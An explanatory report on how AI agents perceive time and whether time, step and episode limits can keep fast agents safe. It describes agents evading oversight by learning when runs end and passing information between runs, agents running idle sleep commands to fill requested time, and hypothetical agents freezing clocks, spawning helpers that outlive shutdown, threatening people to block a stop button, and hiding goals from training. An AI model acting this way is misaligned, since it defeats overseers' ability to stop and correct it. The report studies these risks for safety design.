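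Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, asked how long each would take, and then timed the work. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

The models could not reliably rank tasks by length either. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task that sounded harder finished sooner, such as a programming exercise that took 9.4 seconds and an easier-looking logic puzzle that took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the longer task in only two of the pairs, which suggests that it was judging duration by apparent difficulty, though the sample is small. The models were not much better at estimating how long a task had taken after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8, and in longer jobs with tools it estimated 30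 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

Newer agents make smaller errors of the same kind. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three of them to forecast how long 222 tasks would take. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes. In separate runs with no time limit, the median task took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, usually because it was too long.

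The agents' time estimates seem to reflect that they are faster than people. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whether the question was about the agent's own working time or a skilled professional's. The earlier Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For one large programming job, Fable 5 predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

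An agent could decide against seeking power because it overestimates how long its work takes. In the previous section's example, an agent with a speed ratio of 100 needed 2.4 hours to double its output, so the attempt was worthwhile with a five-hour horizon. If the agent overestimated its working time threefold, it would expect the attempt to take 7.2 hours and would have no reason to start. Developers couldn't rely on this protection, because it would disappear as soon as the agent learned how fast it was.

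### Counting tokens, turns and events

If a model cannot observe time directly, it may estimate time from the amount of text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) proposes this as the Token-Time Hypothesis. It relates the two quantities by

T = n × V

where T is the elapsed time, n is the number of tokens and V is the number of seconds per token, with separate values of V for reading and writing.

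An agent that relied on this rule would misjudge the time whenever its speed changed. At 62 tokens per second, an agent writing continuously produces about 37,000 tokens in ten minutes. If a customer switched on a mode that made the agent 2.5 times faster and it kept using the old value of V, it would reach 37,000 tokens after four minutes and conclude that ten minutes had passed. Its horizon would in effect be 37,000 tokens, not ten minutes. With an accurate clock, the same agent could fit 93,000 tokens of thinking into the full ten minutes, so a clock could give a fast agent more room for strategy without changing its goal.

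Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found evidence that agents rely on traces of their own activity. They had agents complete 23 tasks with no requested duration, then asked how long each run had taken. With the record of the run available, the agents estimated the time fairly well, and Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The record contained many clues, such as file dates and the time each program had taken to run, and many agents searched it for clock readings.

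The researchers then removed the timestamps and other explicit clues. Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, while Astra's and Fable 5.1's reached about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0, so the remaining text still gave them a rough idea of the time.

The number of events in a run can be a good guide to how long the run took. An earlier study of 200 runs each of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex found that the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. These correlations do not show that the agents were counting events, but an agent that did so could keep reasonable time until the time per event changed.

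### Asked to work for an hour

Most real agents can check a clock, so it also matters whether they act on what it shows. In its main experiment, *AgentTime* added an instruction to each of the 222 tasks, telling the agent to work for the full length of a stated time. The tasks included science questions, programming, office work and AI research. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested time for each attempt. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Every agent had some way to check the time.

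| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

The last column compares runs of the same task, which keeps the difficulty constant. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko summarise the relationship with a slope, b, where

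running time ∝ (requested time)ᵇ

An agent that followed the clock exactly would have a slope of 1, and one that ignored the request would have a slope of 0. Astra's slope was 0.90, Sol's was 0.58 and Fable 5.1's was 0.24.

On one randomly chosen science question, the agents received requests to work for 75 seconds, 5 minutes and 20 minutes. Astra took 1.4, 5.1 and 20.2 minutes. Fable 5.1 took 1.6 minutes, 35 seconds and 40 seconds. In general, Fable 5.1 ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones, because it mostly worked for as long as the task needed.

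Fable 5.1 responded more to the clock when a task had no natural end. On open-ended work, such as improving a program's score in a contest, its slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other tasks. If asked to work 16 times longer, it would work about eight times longer on open-ended tasks, but only about 1.6 times longer on the rest. Seeking power has no natural end either, so an agent that stops promptly after answering a question might not stop promptly once it starts gathering resources.

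The difference between the agents came mainly from the models. Fable 5.1 normally runs in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so the researchers swapped the tools on 34 tasks. Fable 5.1 still finished only 1 of 98 runs on time. Astra's on-time share fell from 61% to 27%, but its running times still followed the requests fairly closely, with a slope of 0.78. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's decline.

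Agents can also start counting late. In one of the swapped runs, Fable 5.1 was asked to take 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then measured the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. If a time limit depends on the agent checking a clock, it cannot interrupt a long stretch of thinking in which the agent doesn't do so.

An agent could finish on time without working for the whole period. The researchers examined 158 of Astra's runs that had usable records. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. The longest requested time produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

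Each agent attempted each task only once at each duration, and all the requests used the same wording. The study also does not show whether the agents would keep time as well if they ran much faster, and there is little direct evidence on that question. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest testing whether very fast hardware, or telling agents how fast they are, would improve their estimates.

### Deadlines in seconds and in turns

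An agent that loses track of time may still handle a limit on its own turns very well. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate the terms of a job offer, such as salary, holidays and start date. Both sides could do better by trading concessions. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this rule but had no clock.

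When two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model were told the deadline only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. When each message also showed the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300, or 32%. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the agents were much more likely to accept them when they could see the time remaining.

When the researchers replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. The average message in the first experiment was 93 words long and used about 37 seconds, so even the 240-second deadline left room for about six messages. The agents could negotiate well in that many messages when the limit was given in messages, but not when they had to work out the number from the seconds. Sehgal and colleagues do not treat the two conditions as an exact match, because longer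 messages use up more of the available time under a deadline but don't count extra toward a message limit.

Missing information was only part of the problem. In another version, each message included a reminder to act with urgency but didn't say how much time was left. These reminders led to more deals than the countdown did, which suggests that the model had trouble deciding to compromise based on the number of seconds left.

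The researchers also instructed agents to keep track of the time themselves. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Instructed to track the time | Shown the time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 chat model | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Tracking the time helped two of the three models. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten model configurations in the wider comparison. Some of the other five closed so few deals under any condition that their results are weak evidence about their sense of time. All of these models are older than Astra, and the study had no human negotiators for comparison.

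Long reasoning can also use up the time a model is trying to manage. When told the deadline only once, Qwen3-8B, a small model, closed about 31% of deals with its reasoning mode off and none with it on. In reasoning mode, it wrote around 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after very few turns.

### Time that passes between messages

Agents also have to account for time that passes while they are doing nothing. If a user asks for a share price twice, an hour apart, the agent should look it up again, but it need not do so for the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can tell such cases apart, using more than 1,800 conversations across 76 scenarios. Each conversation had three versions, differing only in how long the user waited before the last question. At least five people judged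 whether the agent should look up the answer again, and the researchers kept the cases with clear judgements.

On a scale where random guessing earns 50%, the best of 18 models scored just over 55% when messages had no timestamps. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. The timestamps led most models to look things up more often, including when people thought it unnecessary.

The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information is. If so, they would again be going by their own steps rather than the clock. They could then treat fresh information as old after twenty quick messages, or fail to notice that information is out of date when a single message arrives after a month's silence.

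Training can change this behaviour. A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect, but a single round of training on examples greatly improved several small models. In *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), the system fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into a small model's internal computation, and the model learned to use it to choose suitable actions, such as refreshing stored data or waiting for a job to finish. It was right 93% of the time with the signal and 55% without it.

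When Siavoshian and colleagues gave the model elapsed times from the wrong examples, its accuracy fell to 33% because it acted on the false times. Training can therefore make a model follow a clock, even when the clock is wrong. The researchers do not claim that the model had learned to keep time by itself.

### A good timekeeper can still plan ahead

An agent's timekeeping is separate from its goal horizon. An employee who leaves the office at exactly five o'clock may still be saving for a pension. Astra's close attention to requested durations doesn't show whether it would value access to a computer after the run ended. Fable 5.1's weak response to the same requests doesn't show that its horizon is measured in steps, since it may stop when it thinks the task is done.

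In the negotiation study, agents could earn no points after the deadline, so the payoffs gave them no reason to look further ahead. They still let the time run out without a deal. An agent whose own goals had a short horizon could similarly misjudge when that horizon ended and continue a plan for longer than its developers expected.

Good timekeeping could help an agent with long-term goals, because knowing when a run will end makes it easier to prepare for what comes next. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation that Sydney Von Arx and colleagues published in September 2026, about agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs. The agents reportedly used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end and public wikis to share information between runs. By contrast, *AgentTime* does not treat stopping early or sleeping as evidence that an agent was evading oversight.

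To find out how far ahead an agent cares, researchers would have to offer it a choice between rewards at different times. Carlsmith describes a version in which a model can give up gold coins within an episode to get more coins later. Repeating the offer at different speeds could also show whether the agent measures the delay in clock time or in its own steps. Suppose an agent takes six steps a minute and will wait up to ten minutes, or 60 steps, for the extra coins. If it runs ten times as fast, it should still accept coins that arrive after five minutes if it goes by the clock, but refuse them if it goes by its own steps, because five minutes would now be 300 steps.

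None of these timekeeping studies offered agents such a choice. An advanced model's choices would also be hard to interpret. Carlsmith warns that a model that understands its training might turn down the later coins to protect its desire for them, since accepting them would lead its developers to change its goals.

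## Can a time limit written into the goal hold?

A time limit written into an ideal agent's goal can give it a strong reason to shut down on time. The proof of this concerns the best possible plan, so it applies only if the agent has the goal its developers wrote, can tell the time and can reliably switch itself off. Even then, the limit does not restrict how much a fast agent does before it shuts down or how long the effects last.

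### A timer made of rewards

A server can end an agent's run after ten minutes, but the agent's goal may still depend on what happens in the eleventh. A shutdown timer instead makes stopping part of the goal. One design builds such a goal in three steps.

First, the reward depends on the time. Reinforcement learning usually applies one reward rule at every step of an endless future and discounts later rewards. A time-bounded utility function can use a different rule at each step, and it ends after N steps:

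U = R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂) + … + R_N(s_N, a_N)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and Rₜ is the reward rule for that step. The limit is a countdown to a fixed moment, not a window that moves forward with the agent.

Second, the designer puts two such goals in sequence. The first covers the task, and the next lasts one more step, with a reward that depends only on whether the agent has shut down.

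Third, the designer makes the penalty for still running larger than anything the agent could gain from the task. If each step of the task earns between r_min and r_max, the agent's choices can change its total by at most

M = N(r_max − r_min)

In the final stage, an agent that has shut down gets 0 and an agent that is still running gets −K·M, where K is greater than 1.

If some plan is certain to shut the agent down in time, the best plan leaves it running with a probability of at most 1/K. To see why, call that probability f. Even if the best plan earns r_max at every step, its expected total is at most N·r_max − f·K·M. The plan that is certain to shut down earns at least N·r_min, and the best plan cannot do worse than that, so

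N·r_max − f·K·M ≥ N·r_min

Rearranging gives M ≥ f·K·M, so f ≤ 1/K. With K = 1,000, an optimal agent has at least a 99.9% probability of shutting down on time.

An agent can find the best plan by working backwards from the end with the finite-horizon Bellman equation. If the agent can observe the whole state, the equation is

Q(t, s, a) = Rₜ(s, a) + E[max Q(t + 1, s′, a′)]

In words, the value of taking action a in state s at step t is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, s′, assuming the agent then takes its best action, a′. Q is zero after the final step. The version for an endless future leaves out t and multiplies the second term by γ.

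Suppose a laundry robot has ten steps, earns one point for each step it spends folding, and loses 10,000 points if it hasn't shut down by the end of step 10. At step 10, folding is worth 1 − 10,000 and shutting down is worth 0, so it shuts down. At step 9, it can fold and still shut down at the next step, so it folds. The best plan is to fold for nine steps and then shut down. If each attempt to shut down failed 1% of the time, the robot would start trying at step 9, to leave time for a second attempt.

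### Why a timer is easier than a button

A shutdown button is harder to design because the agent can influence whether people press it. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work well. An agent that expects more reward from its ordinary goal than from shutting down has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects more from shutting down, it has a reason to provoke them into pressing it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on this problem and reportedly gave up without solving it.

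A newer approach trains agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they don't care how long a run lasts. Simple agents in small grid worlds have learned to be useful while staying neutral about run length. Critics object that deceiving people may help an agent at any run length, and that the deception could delay a shutdown as a side effect.

With a timer, step N arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent can't prevent or trigger it. But people have no say once the run starts. The timer also does little for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), because the agent may still resist anyone who tries to stop it early.

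In *All of Tom DAVID's Comments + Replies*, David asks what would stop an AI from convincing people that respecting the timer is bad. Changing people's minds wouldn't help an agent with exactly the goal above, since it would still get the penalty. The worry is more serious if people can extend the limit, or if the AI wants more time for some other goal.

The shutdown stage also needs careful wording. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much money as possible for a day and then maximise the probability that it is off. Critics point out that the surest way to stay off is to ensure nobody can ever turn it back on, which could mean getting rid of everybody. The design above avoids this by checking whether the agent is off only once, just after the limit, and giving no reward for staying off later.

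### What a faster agent does to the guarantee

The proof requires the penalty to be much larger than M, which grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent takes one step per second for ten minutes and can earn up to one point per step. M is then 600, so K = 1,000 gives a penalty of 600,000. If the agent becomes 100 times faster and the designer doesn't change the penalty, M rises to 60,000 and the agent might accept up to a 10% chance of missing the shutdown. At 1,000 times the original speed, M equals the penalty and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Scaling each reward by the length of its step, as Tallec and colleagues do, keeps M constant and restores the guarantee.

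With that repair, the timer ends the run at ten minutes however fast the agent is. It doesn't limit what the agent does in those ten minutes, and the faster the agent, the shorter the horizon at which seeking power becomes worthwhile. The timer also restricts the agent to tasks it can finish within the limit, and at extreme speeds the added safety isn't worth that restriction. If an agent could do something within its limit that protected the whole world, it could probably also take control of the world in that time.

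The time limit also gives the agent no reason to care about effects that outlast the run. If such an agent had to put up a building by Friday, it would gain nothing from keeping the building standing on Saturday. Any resources left over at the limit are worthless to it too. In models of decisions under a deadline, a rational agent becomes less selective about how it uses its resources as time runs out. For an AI, those resources could include its owner's money and reputation.

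Shortening the horizon of a well-meaning agent makes its behaviour worse at first, because it sacrifices the future for quick results. With a much shorter horizon, the agent can no longer do much damage and becomes easier to control. How short the horizon must be depends on the agent's abilities, and some researchers would not trust even a limit of a few seconds.

### Deals with agents that live longer

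A time-bounded agent may serve other agents' long-term goals if they offer it something in return. The laundry robot has no use for resources next year, but another AI might. The robot could build a long-lived program that gathers resources for that AI, in exchange for help with the folding now.

Defenders of the timer accept this objection. They claim that the timer avoids adding new long-term incentives, but agree that it can't remove incentives that come from the AI's surroundings. The trading partner doesn't need long-term goals, since a series of short-lived agents could each trade with the next, and the network as a whole could accumulate power.

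The limit restricts which deals an agent can make. An agent that stops caring after ten minutes can't credibly promise to do anything after that, so a partner would insist on delivery before the limit. It can sell a password or a finished program, but not a year of service. Speed weakens this restriction because a faster agent can produce more valuable goods before the limit, and two programs can bargain without waiting for people. Developers could reduce the danger by controlling whom the agent can contact.

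The simulation scenario from the first section is a more exotic deal of this kind, made with AIs that have already taken over the world. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls it highly speculative because it requires particular views about probability and decision theory, as well as several specific guesses about who would run the simulations.

### Helpers without a time limit

An agent that creates helpers or successors has no reason to give them a time limit. It has no reason to make them long-lived either, but a helper without a limit may be easier to build, and the agent loses nothing if the helper keeps running. The agent's own time limit could therefore work perfectly and still not stop the helpers it created.

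The obvious fix is to define shutdown to include everything the agent started. With K = 1,000, the expected penalty for a 0.1% chance of leaving a helper running would then equal the most reward the agent could get from the whole task. That would make the agent very cautious about launching programs it couldn't stop. But the definition would have to cover copies on other computers, programs that start further programs, and perhaps people the agent has hired, because the penalty wouldn't apply to anything left out.

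### Doubts about whether time is up

An agent that is unsure of the time may keep working in case its clock is fast. It may also doubt that it will shut down, and arrange for something to outlive it and finish the job. A goal intended to limit the agent's influence would then give it a reason to extend that influence.

Defenders reply that the proof assumes a plan that is certain to work, which is a reasonable approximation for a robot with a reliable switch. Critics answer that a rational agent should never be completely certain that a plan will work. If the best plan still fails with probability ε, the same derivation gives f ≤ 1/K + ε, and removing that risk is worth ε·K·M to the agent. The next table shows the results for an illustrative ten-minute run in which the agent earns reward at the maximum rate and ε is 0.1%.

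| K | Greatest chance of still running | Working time the agent would give up to remove the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1% | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 1.1% | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 10 minutes |

A larger penalty (a higher K) makes shutdown more likely but also justifies more elaborate precautions. Defenders therefore recommend not setting K too high, so that building a successor isn't worthwhile. Speed undermines this advice. A precaution that takes a minute of thought isn't worthwhile at K = 10, but an agent more than ten times as fast could do it in under six seconds.

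The advice also depends on the agent having more useful ways to spend its time. If it finishes its task with half the run left, it can take precautions without giving up any work on the task, so even a tiny benefit would justify them. One suggested remedy is a tie-breaking rule that the agent should use as little energy as possible once it has done as well as it can. That rule helps only if the agent regards the task as finished, since any remaining chance of improving the main result would take priority over saving energy.

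### Goals that imitate people, and goals that training changes

A task can also fit within a time limit and still involve long-term planning. Suppose a company rewards an agent, over a ten-minute period, for writing what an ambitious executive would write. Executives plan years ahead, so the most accurate imitation would include messages that build alliances and win future budgets. The agent would take steps towards long-term power only because those steps score well within the ten minutes. The time limit can't prevent this, so the designer has to choose a different task.

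More generally, training a model on a time-limited goal doesn't ensure that it learns that goal. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might instead learn to maximise gold coins over all time, and could score just as well. It might even score better if the unlimited goal were simpler and left more of the model's capacity for finding coins.

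Evolution is a loose parallel. It has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about such effects.

Calculating every value of Q exactly would avoid the problem, because the agent would then follow the specified goal by construction. This is impractical for an agent with as many possible observations and actions as a coding assistant, so developers must rely on approximate training. The trained agent may behave as intended in familiar situations but pursue a goal without a time limit in new ones.

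Shutdown is also awkward to train, because an agent that has switched itself off produces no further behaviour to correct. Developers can train an agent in simulation to send a signal when a clock passes a certain time. But the signal only stands in for the intended behaviour, which is to stop at the actual time and leave no harmful arrangements behind.

Developers could also try to correct the goal by giving the model the previous section's choice between coins now and more coins later, and training it not to take the later coins. Carlsmith thinks this is most likely to work before the model understands that it is in training, when a model with no time limit on its goal would still tend to reveal itself.

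### Stopping the clock

Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, warns that an AI could manipulate a particular definition of time, for example by stopping and starting its internal clock. The argument for the timer, by contrast, is that an agent would leave its clock alone. It would judge any change to the clock by its present goal, and foresee that the altered version would miss the limit and incur an enormous penalty.

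Both can be right, because they rest on different assumptions.

| Question | No reason to tamper | Possible reason to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the penalty? | Ten minutes actually pass | The clock reads ten minutes |
| Do pauses count? | Yes | No, only running time counts |
| How does the agent judge a change to itself? | By its present goal | By the reward it would receive after the change |
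| Does the agent follow the specified goal perfectly? | Yes | No, it makes mistakes or learned another goal |

If the penalty for exceeding a ten-minute limit depends on the clock reading, an agent can avoid it by freezing the clock at nine minutes and 59 seconds, then keep earning. If only running time counts, an agent could obey the limit and still plan a year ahead. It could work for five minutes, pause for a year while an investment grew, and collect the proceeds in its remaining five minutes.

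If the clock is always right during training, an agent that cares about the actual time behaves the same as one that cares about the clock's reading, so it is hard to tell which goal an agent has. To tell them apart, developers would need to include cases in which the clock is wrong and the agent has other evidence of the time. Even an agent with the right goal might alter itself by mistake. In mathematical models, agents that sometimes choose a worse action can gradually corrupt their own goals by modifying themselves.

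A clock outside the agent's reach would remove some of these opportunities. One proposal is to launch a space probe years in advance to broadcast digitally signed time messages. The agent could verify each message but not forge one, and chasing the probe would take far longer than the run. But a signed message only proves that the current time is no earlier than the time it gives, so an agent could ignore new messages and keep using an old one. The system should therefore treat the absence of a fresh signal as the end of the run.

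The interval between signals must also suit the agent's speed. If the probe broadcasts once a minute, an agent with a speed ratio of 50 does 50 minutes' worth of thinking between messages. A server that independently cuts off the run would also help. An agent with a genuine timer goal would have no reason to resist a cut-off that came just after its own shutdown.

### Short runs with a decision to continue

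Many useful jobs take longer than any limit that looks safe. Developers could divide such a job into short runs. After each run, the agent would pause and somebody would decide whether to start another. Developers could shorten the runs as agents became more dangerous. Training must not use results from the next run to adjust the agent's behaviour in the present one, because the agent would then learn to care about what happens after the pause.

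In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad drafted a design with two levels of renewal. Top-level agents would run for days, and human operators would then decide whether to redeploy them. Those agents would give most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, and a model would decide whether to renew them. By 2024 davidad considered the draft largely outdated by his later work on a programme called Safeguarded AI.

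Repeated short runs could recreate a long horizon if each agent helps the next. Suppose a company starts a new copy of a trading agent every morning and rewards it for that day's profit. If every copy sets up good trades for the next day's copy, they all start with good trades and earn more. Sceptics reply that today's copy can use the trades it was left without setting up any for tomorrow, since yesterday's copy has already shut down and can't punish it.

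The disagreement depends on whether the copies treat their decisions as linked. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that agents that know they reason alike could cooperate without communicating. Each agent can expect that its predecessor made the same choice it is about to make, so choosing to help is evidence that its predecessor helped it.

How developers train the agents also affects whether a time limit holds. *Scheming AIs* describes a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. When Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents on a problem of this kind, the agents learned to take the point if the training method directly reinforced rewarded actions. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, two of the five agents in one set of results cooperated almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignored rewards from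 later days. An agent can therefore learn to work for its successors even when its runs are nominally separate.

If developers can prevent such cooperation, they still have to decide how long each run should last. They could fix how much the agent may do between reviews. Suppose they allow 16 loops of thinking, acting and waiting, each with half an hour of human-speed thought. That adds up to about a working day for a person. In the earlier loop model, the run should last 16 × (c/s + w). The last column below adds a 20-minute human review after each software run. All figures are illustrative.

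| Speed ratio (s) | Run length with 5-second waits | Run length with 10-minute waits | Software runs in an eight-hour shift, with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 10.7 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 49 minutes | 3.5 hours | 7 |
| 50 | 11 minutes | 2.8 hours | 16 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 2.7 hours | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 2.7 hours | 22 |

Developers should set the time limit based on the fastest work the agent could do, whatever its assigned job. At a ratio of 50, an agent given 2.8 hours to allow for waiting on people could instead use that time to run about 248 software loops. A shorter run, or an additional cap on steps, would prevent those extra loops.

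At a ratio of 1,000, the agent also spends more than nine-tenths of the shift waiting for reviewers, and making it even faster would add less than one run. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to let software decide on renewals, as davidad's lower level does. The pauses would then be short enough for a fast agent, but their value would depend on whether the reviewing model detected what a person would have noticed.

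## Do limits on steps, episodes or approval work better?

Limits on steps, episodes or approval can still work when a speed-up would weaken a clock limit, but each has a gap. A step limit stops a fast agent from planning many steps ahead, but a single step can still do great harm. An episode limit works only if what happens after the episode has no effect on training, and approval works only if the overseer can recognise a bad step. Capping time, steps and computation together covers more of these gaps than any one limit does.

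### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that can run forever but never plans more than N steps ahead. The agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. Before each action, it uses the model to simulate a world that ends after N steps and finds the best plan there. It then carries out only the plan's first action in the real world. Because the simulated world contains no rewards after step N, the agent's planning depth and goal horizon are both N steps.

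According to Holtman, such an agent never invests in new abilities that take more than N steps to pay off, so people can more easily see where its actions are leading. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. In an all-out conflict, people could also exploit its short-sightedness.

If the agent runs 100 times faster, its plans cover a hundredth of the clock time but still have at most N steps.

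However, many short plans can add up. Suppose N is 60, the agent earns reward for every computer it controls, and it can take over another computer in 40 steps. It will keep taking over computers without ever planning beyond the next one. At ten steps a second, 40 steps take four seconds, so the agent could take over more than 20,000 computers in a day if it never had to wait.

Holtman recommends several independent safeguards because none removes all the risk on its own. A second design in the same paper has an emergency stop button, a maximum number of steps and a cap on the agent's power, which Holtman measures by how much reward the agent expects to collect. The power cap is there in case the agent improves too quickly for anyone to press the button. The agent plans in a simulated world that leaves out all three safeguards, so it plans as if nobody could stop it and has no direct reason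 to guard the button.

The agent could still have an indirect reason to block access to the button. An agent that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping make them, and the threat would work better if the agent blocked access first. Holtman says people should watch for this move and make sure they can always reach the button before the agent blocks it, which is harder against a faster agent.

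The power cap could also miss a speed-up. Suppose a factory makes paperclips at a fixed rate and the agent discounts future paperclips by the step. If the agent runs 100 times faster, its horizon covers a hundredth of the clock time, so it expects about a hundredth as many paperclips and appears less powerful. Developers could avoid this by measuring expected reward over a fixed period of clock time.

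### Two meanings of "episode"

Developers can also try to make an agent care only about rewards within a single episode. Carlsmith warns that "episode" has two meanings. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

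The two often match, especially if the environment resets after each episode, but developers have to check. For example, they might treat each token a language model predicts as a separate episode, but training also rewards the model for computation that helps it predict later tokens.

Selecting among agents can also lengthen the incentivised episode. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, then keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that could give up points in earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if the training within each game ignored later games.

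The incentivised episode can't be longer than the training itself. If training lasts six months, it can't directly penalise a model for ignoring what happens a year later. This limit is weak for a fast agent, because an agent that runs 100 times faster than a person can do 50 years of thinking in six months.

If an episode is a fixed number of steps, a faster agent finishes it sooner. At 100 times the speed, it could complete up to 100 times as many episodes in a day. Each episode would be short, but the agent would have many more opportunities to use one episode to prepare for the next.

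### Why some short-sighted agents cooperated

The previous section described a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this kind of choice with smaller payoffs. In each round, an agent cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on both that choice and its choice in the round before.

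| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agents had a discount factor of zero, so they should have defected every time. But 10 of the 30 Q-learning agents cooperated in most rounds, some in 80 to 90% of them.

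These agents estimated the value of each action by averaging the rewards that action had earned so far. They couldn't see what they had done in the previous round, but they usually repeated whichever action looked better. An agent that was cooperating had therefore mostly cooperated in the previous round too, so its average for cooperating contained many zeros and few scores of −1.

Occasionally the agent tried defecting and earned half a point, which raised its average for defecting. But if it kept defecting, it began to lose half a point per round, and that average fell again. The averages for defecting and cooperating stayed close together, at around −0.07, and the agent kept returning to cooperation. The method did not count future rewards, but it credited cooperation with the good situations that earlier cooperation had created.

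Krueger and colleagues got this result only by giving each agent an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and starting it in a round that followed cooperation. Without this set-up, every Q-learning agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation across episodes is possible, but not that it is common.

The researchers also found that agents often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth. This happened even though each agent's own learning was short-sighted, particularly in large groups with frequent copying. Carlsmith notes that researchers apply a weak form of the same selection when they try many training methods and keep the ones that work best.

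Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between separate copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. Context swapping also greatly reduced cooperation under population-based training, though some small groups still cooperated in up to 20% of rounds. For the trading agent from the previous section, developers could train each morning's copy on trades left by an unrelated agent.

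The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where the recommendations changed what users wanted to read. The copies of the service diverged, so an agent that moved between them could face a different task each time.

### An episode that ends when a door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a locked room to separate one episode from the next. The agent runs on a computer with no outside connection, sealed in the room with a human operator, and can only display text. The operator reads each message, types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.

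An episode has a fixed number of these exchanges and a time limit. If the operator presses the button to leave, the door opens only after the agent has received zero for all the remaining exchanges. The agent cares only about the current episode, and nothing it does can affect the outside world until the episode is over, so power outside the room is useless to it.

Speed makes little difference to this argument. Suppose an episode has 20 exchanges, each needing half an hour of human-speed thought from the agent and ten minutes from the operator. The episode would take 13 hours and 20 minutes with the agent thinking at human speed. If the agent thought 100 times as fast, it would take nearly three and a half hours, almost all of it spent waiting for the operator.

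However, Cohen and colleagues include the operator to judge work that a program can't, not as a safety measure. For simpler tasks, a program could give the rewards. That would remove the delays, but the door would still keep the agent's rewards separate from the outside world.

The argument could fail if the agent wrongly believed that its reward was the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the memory.

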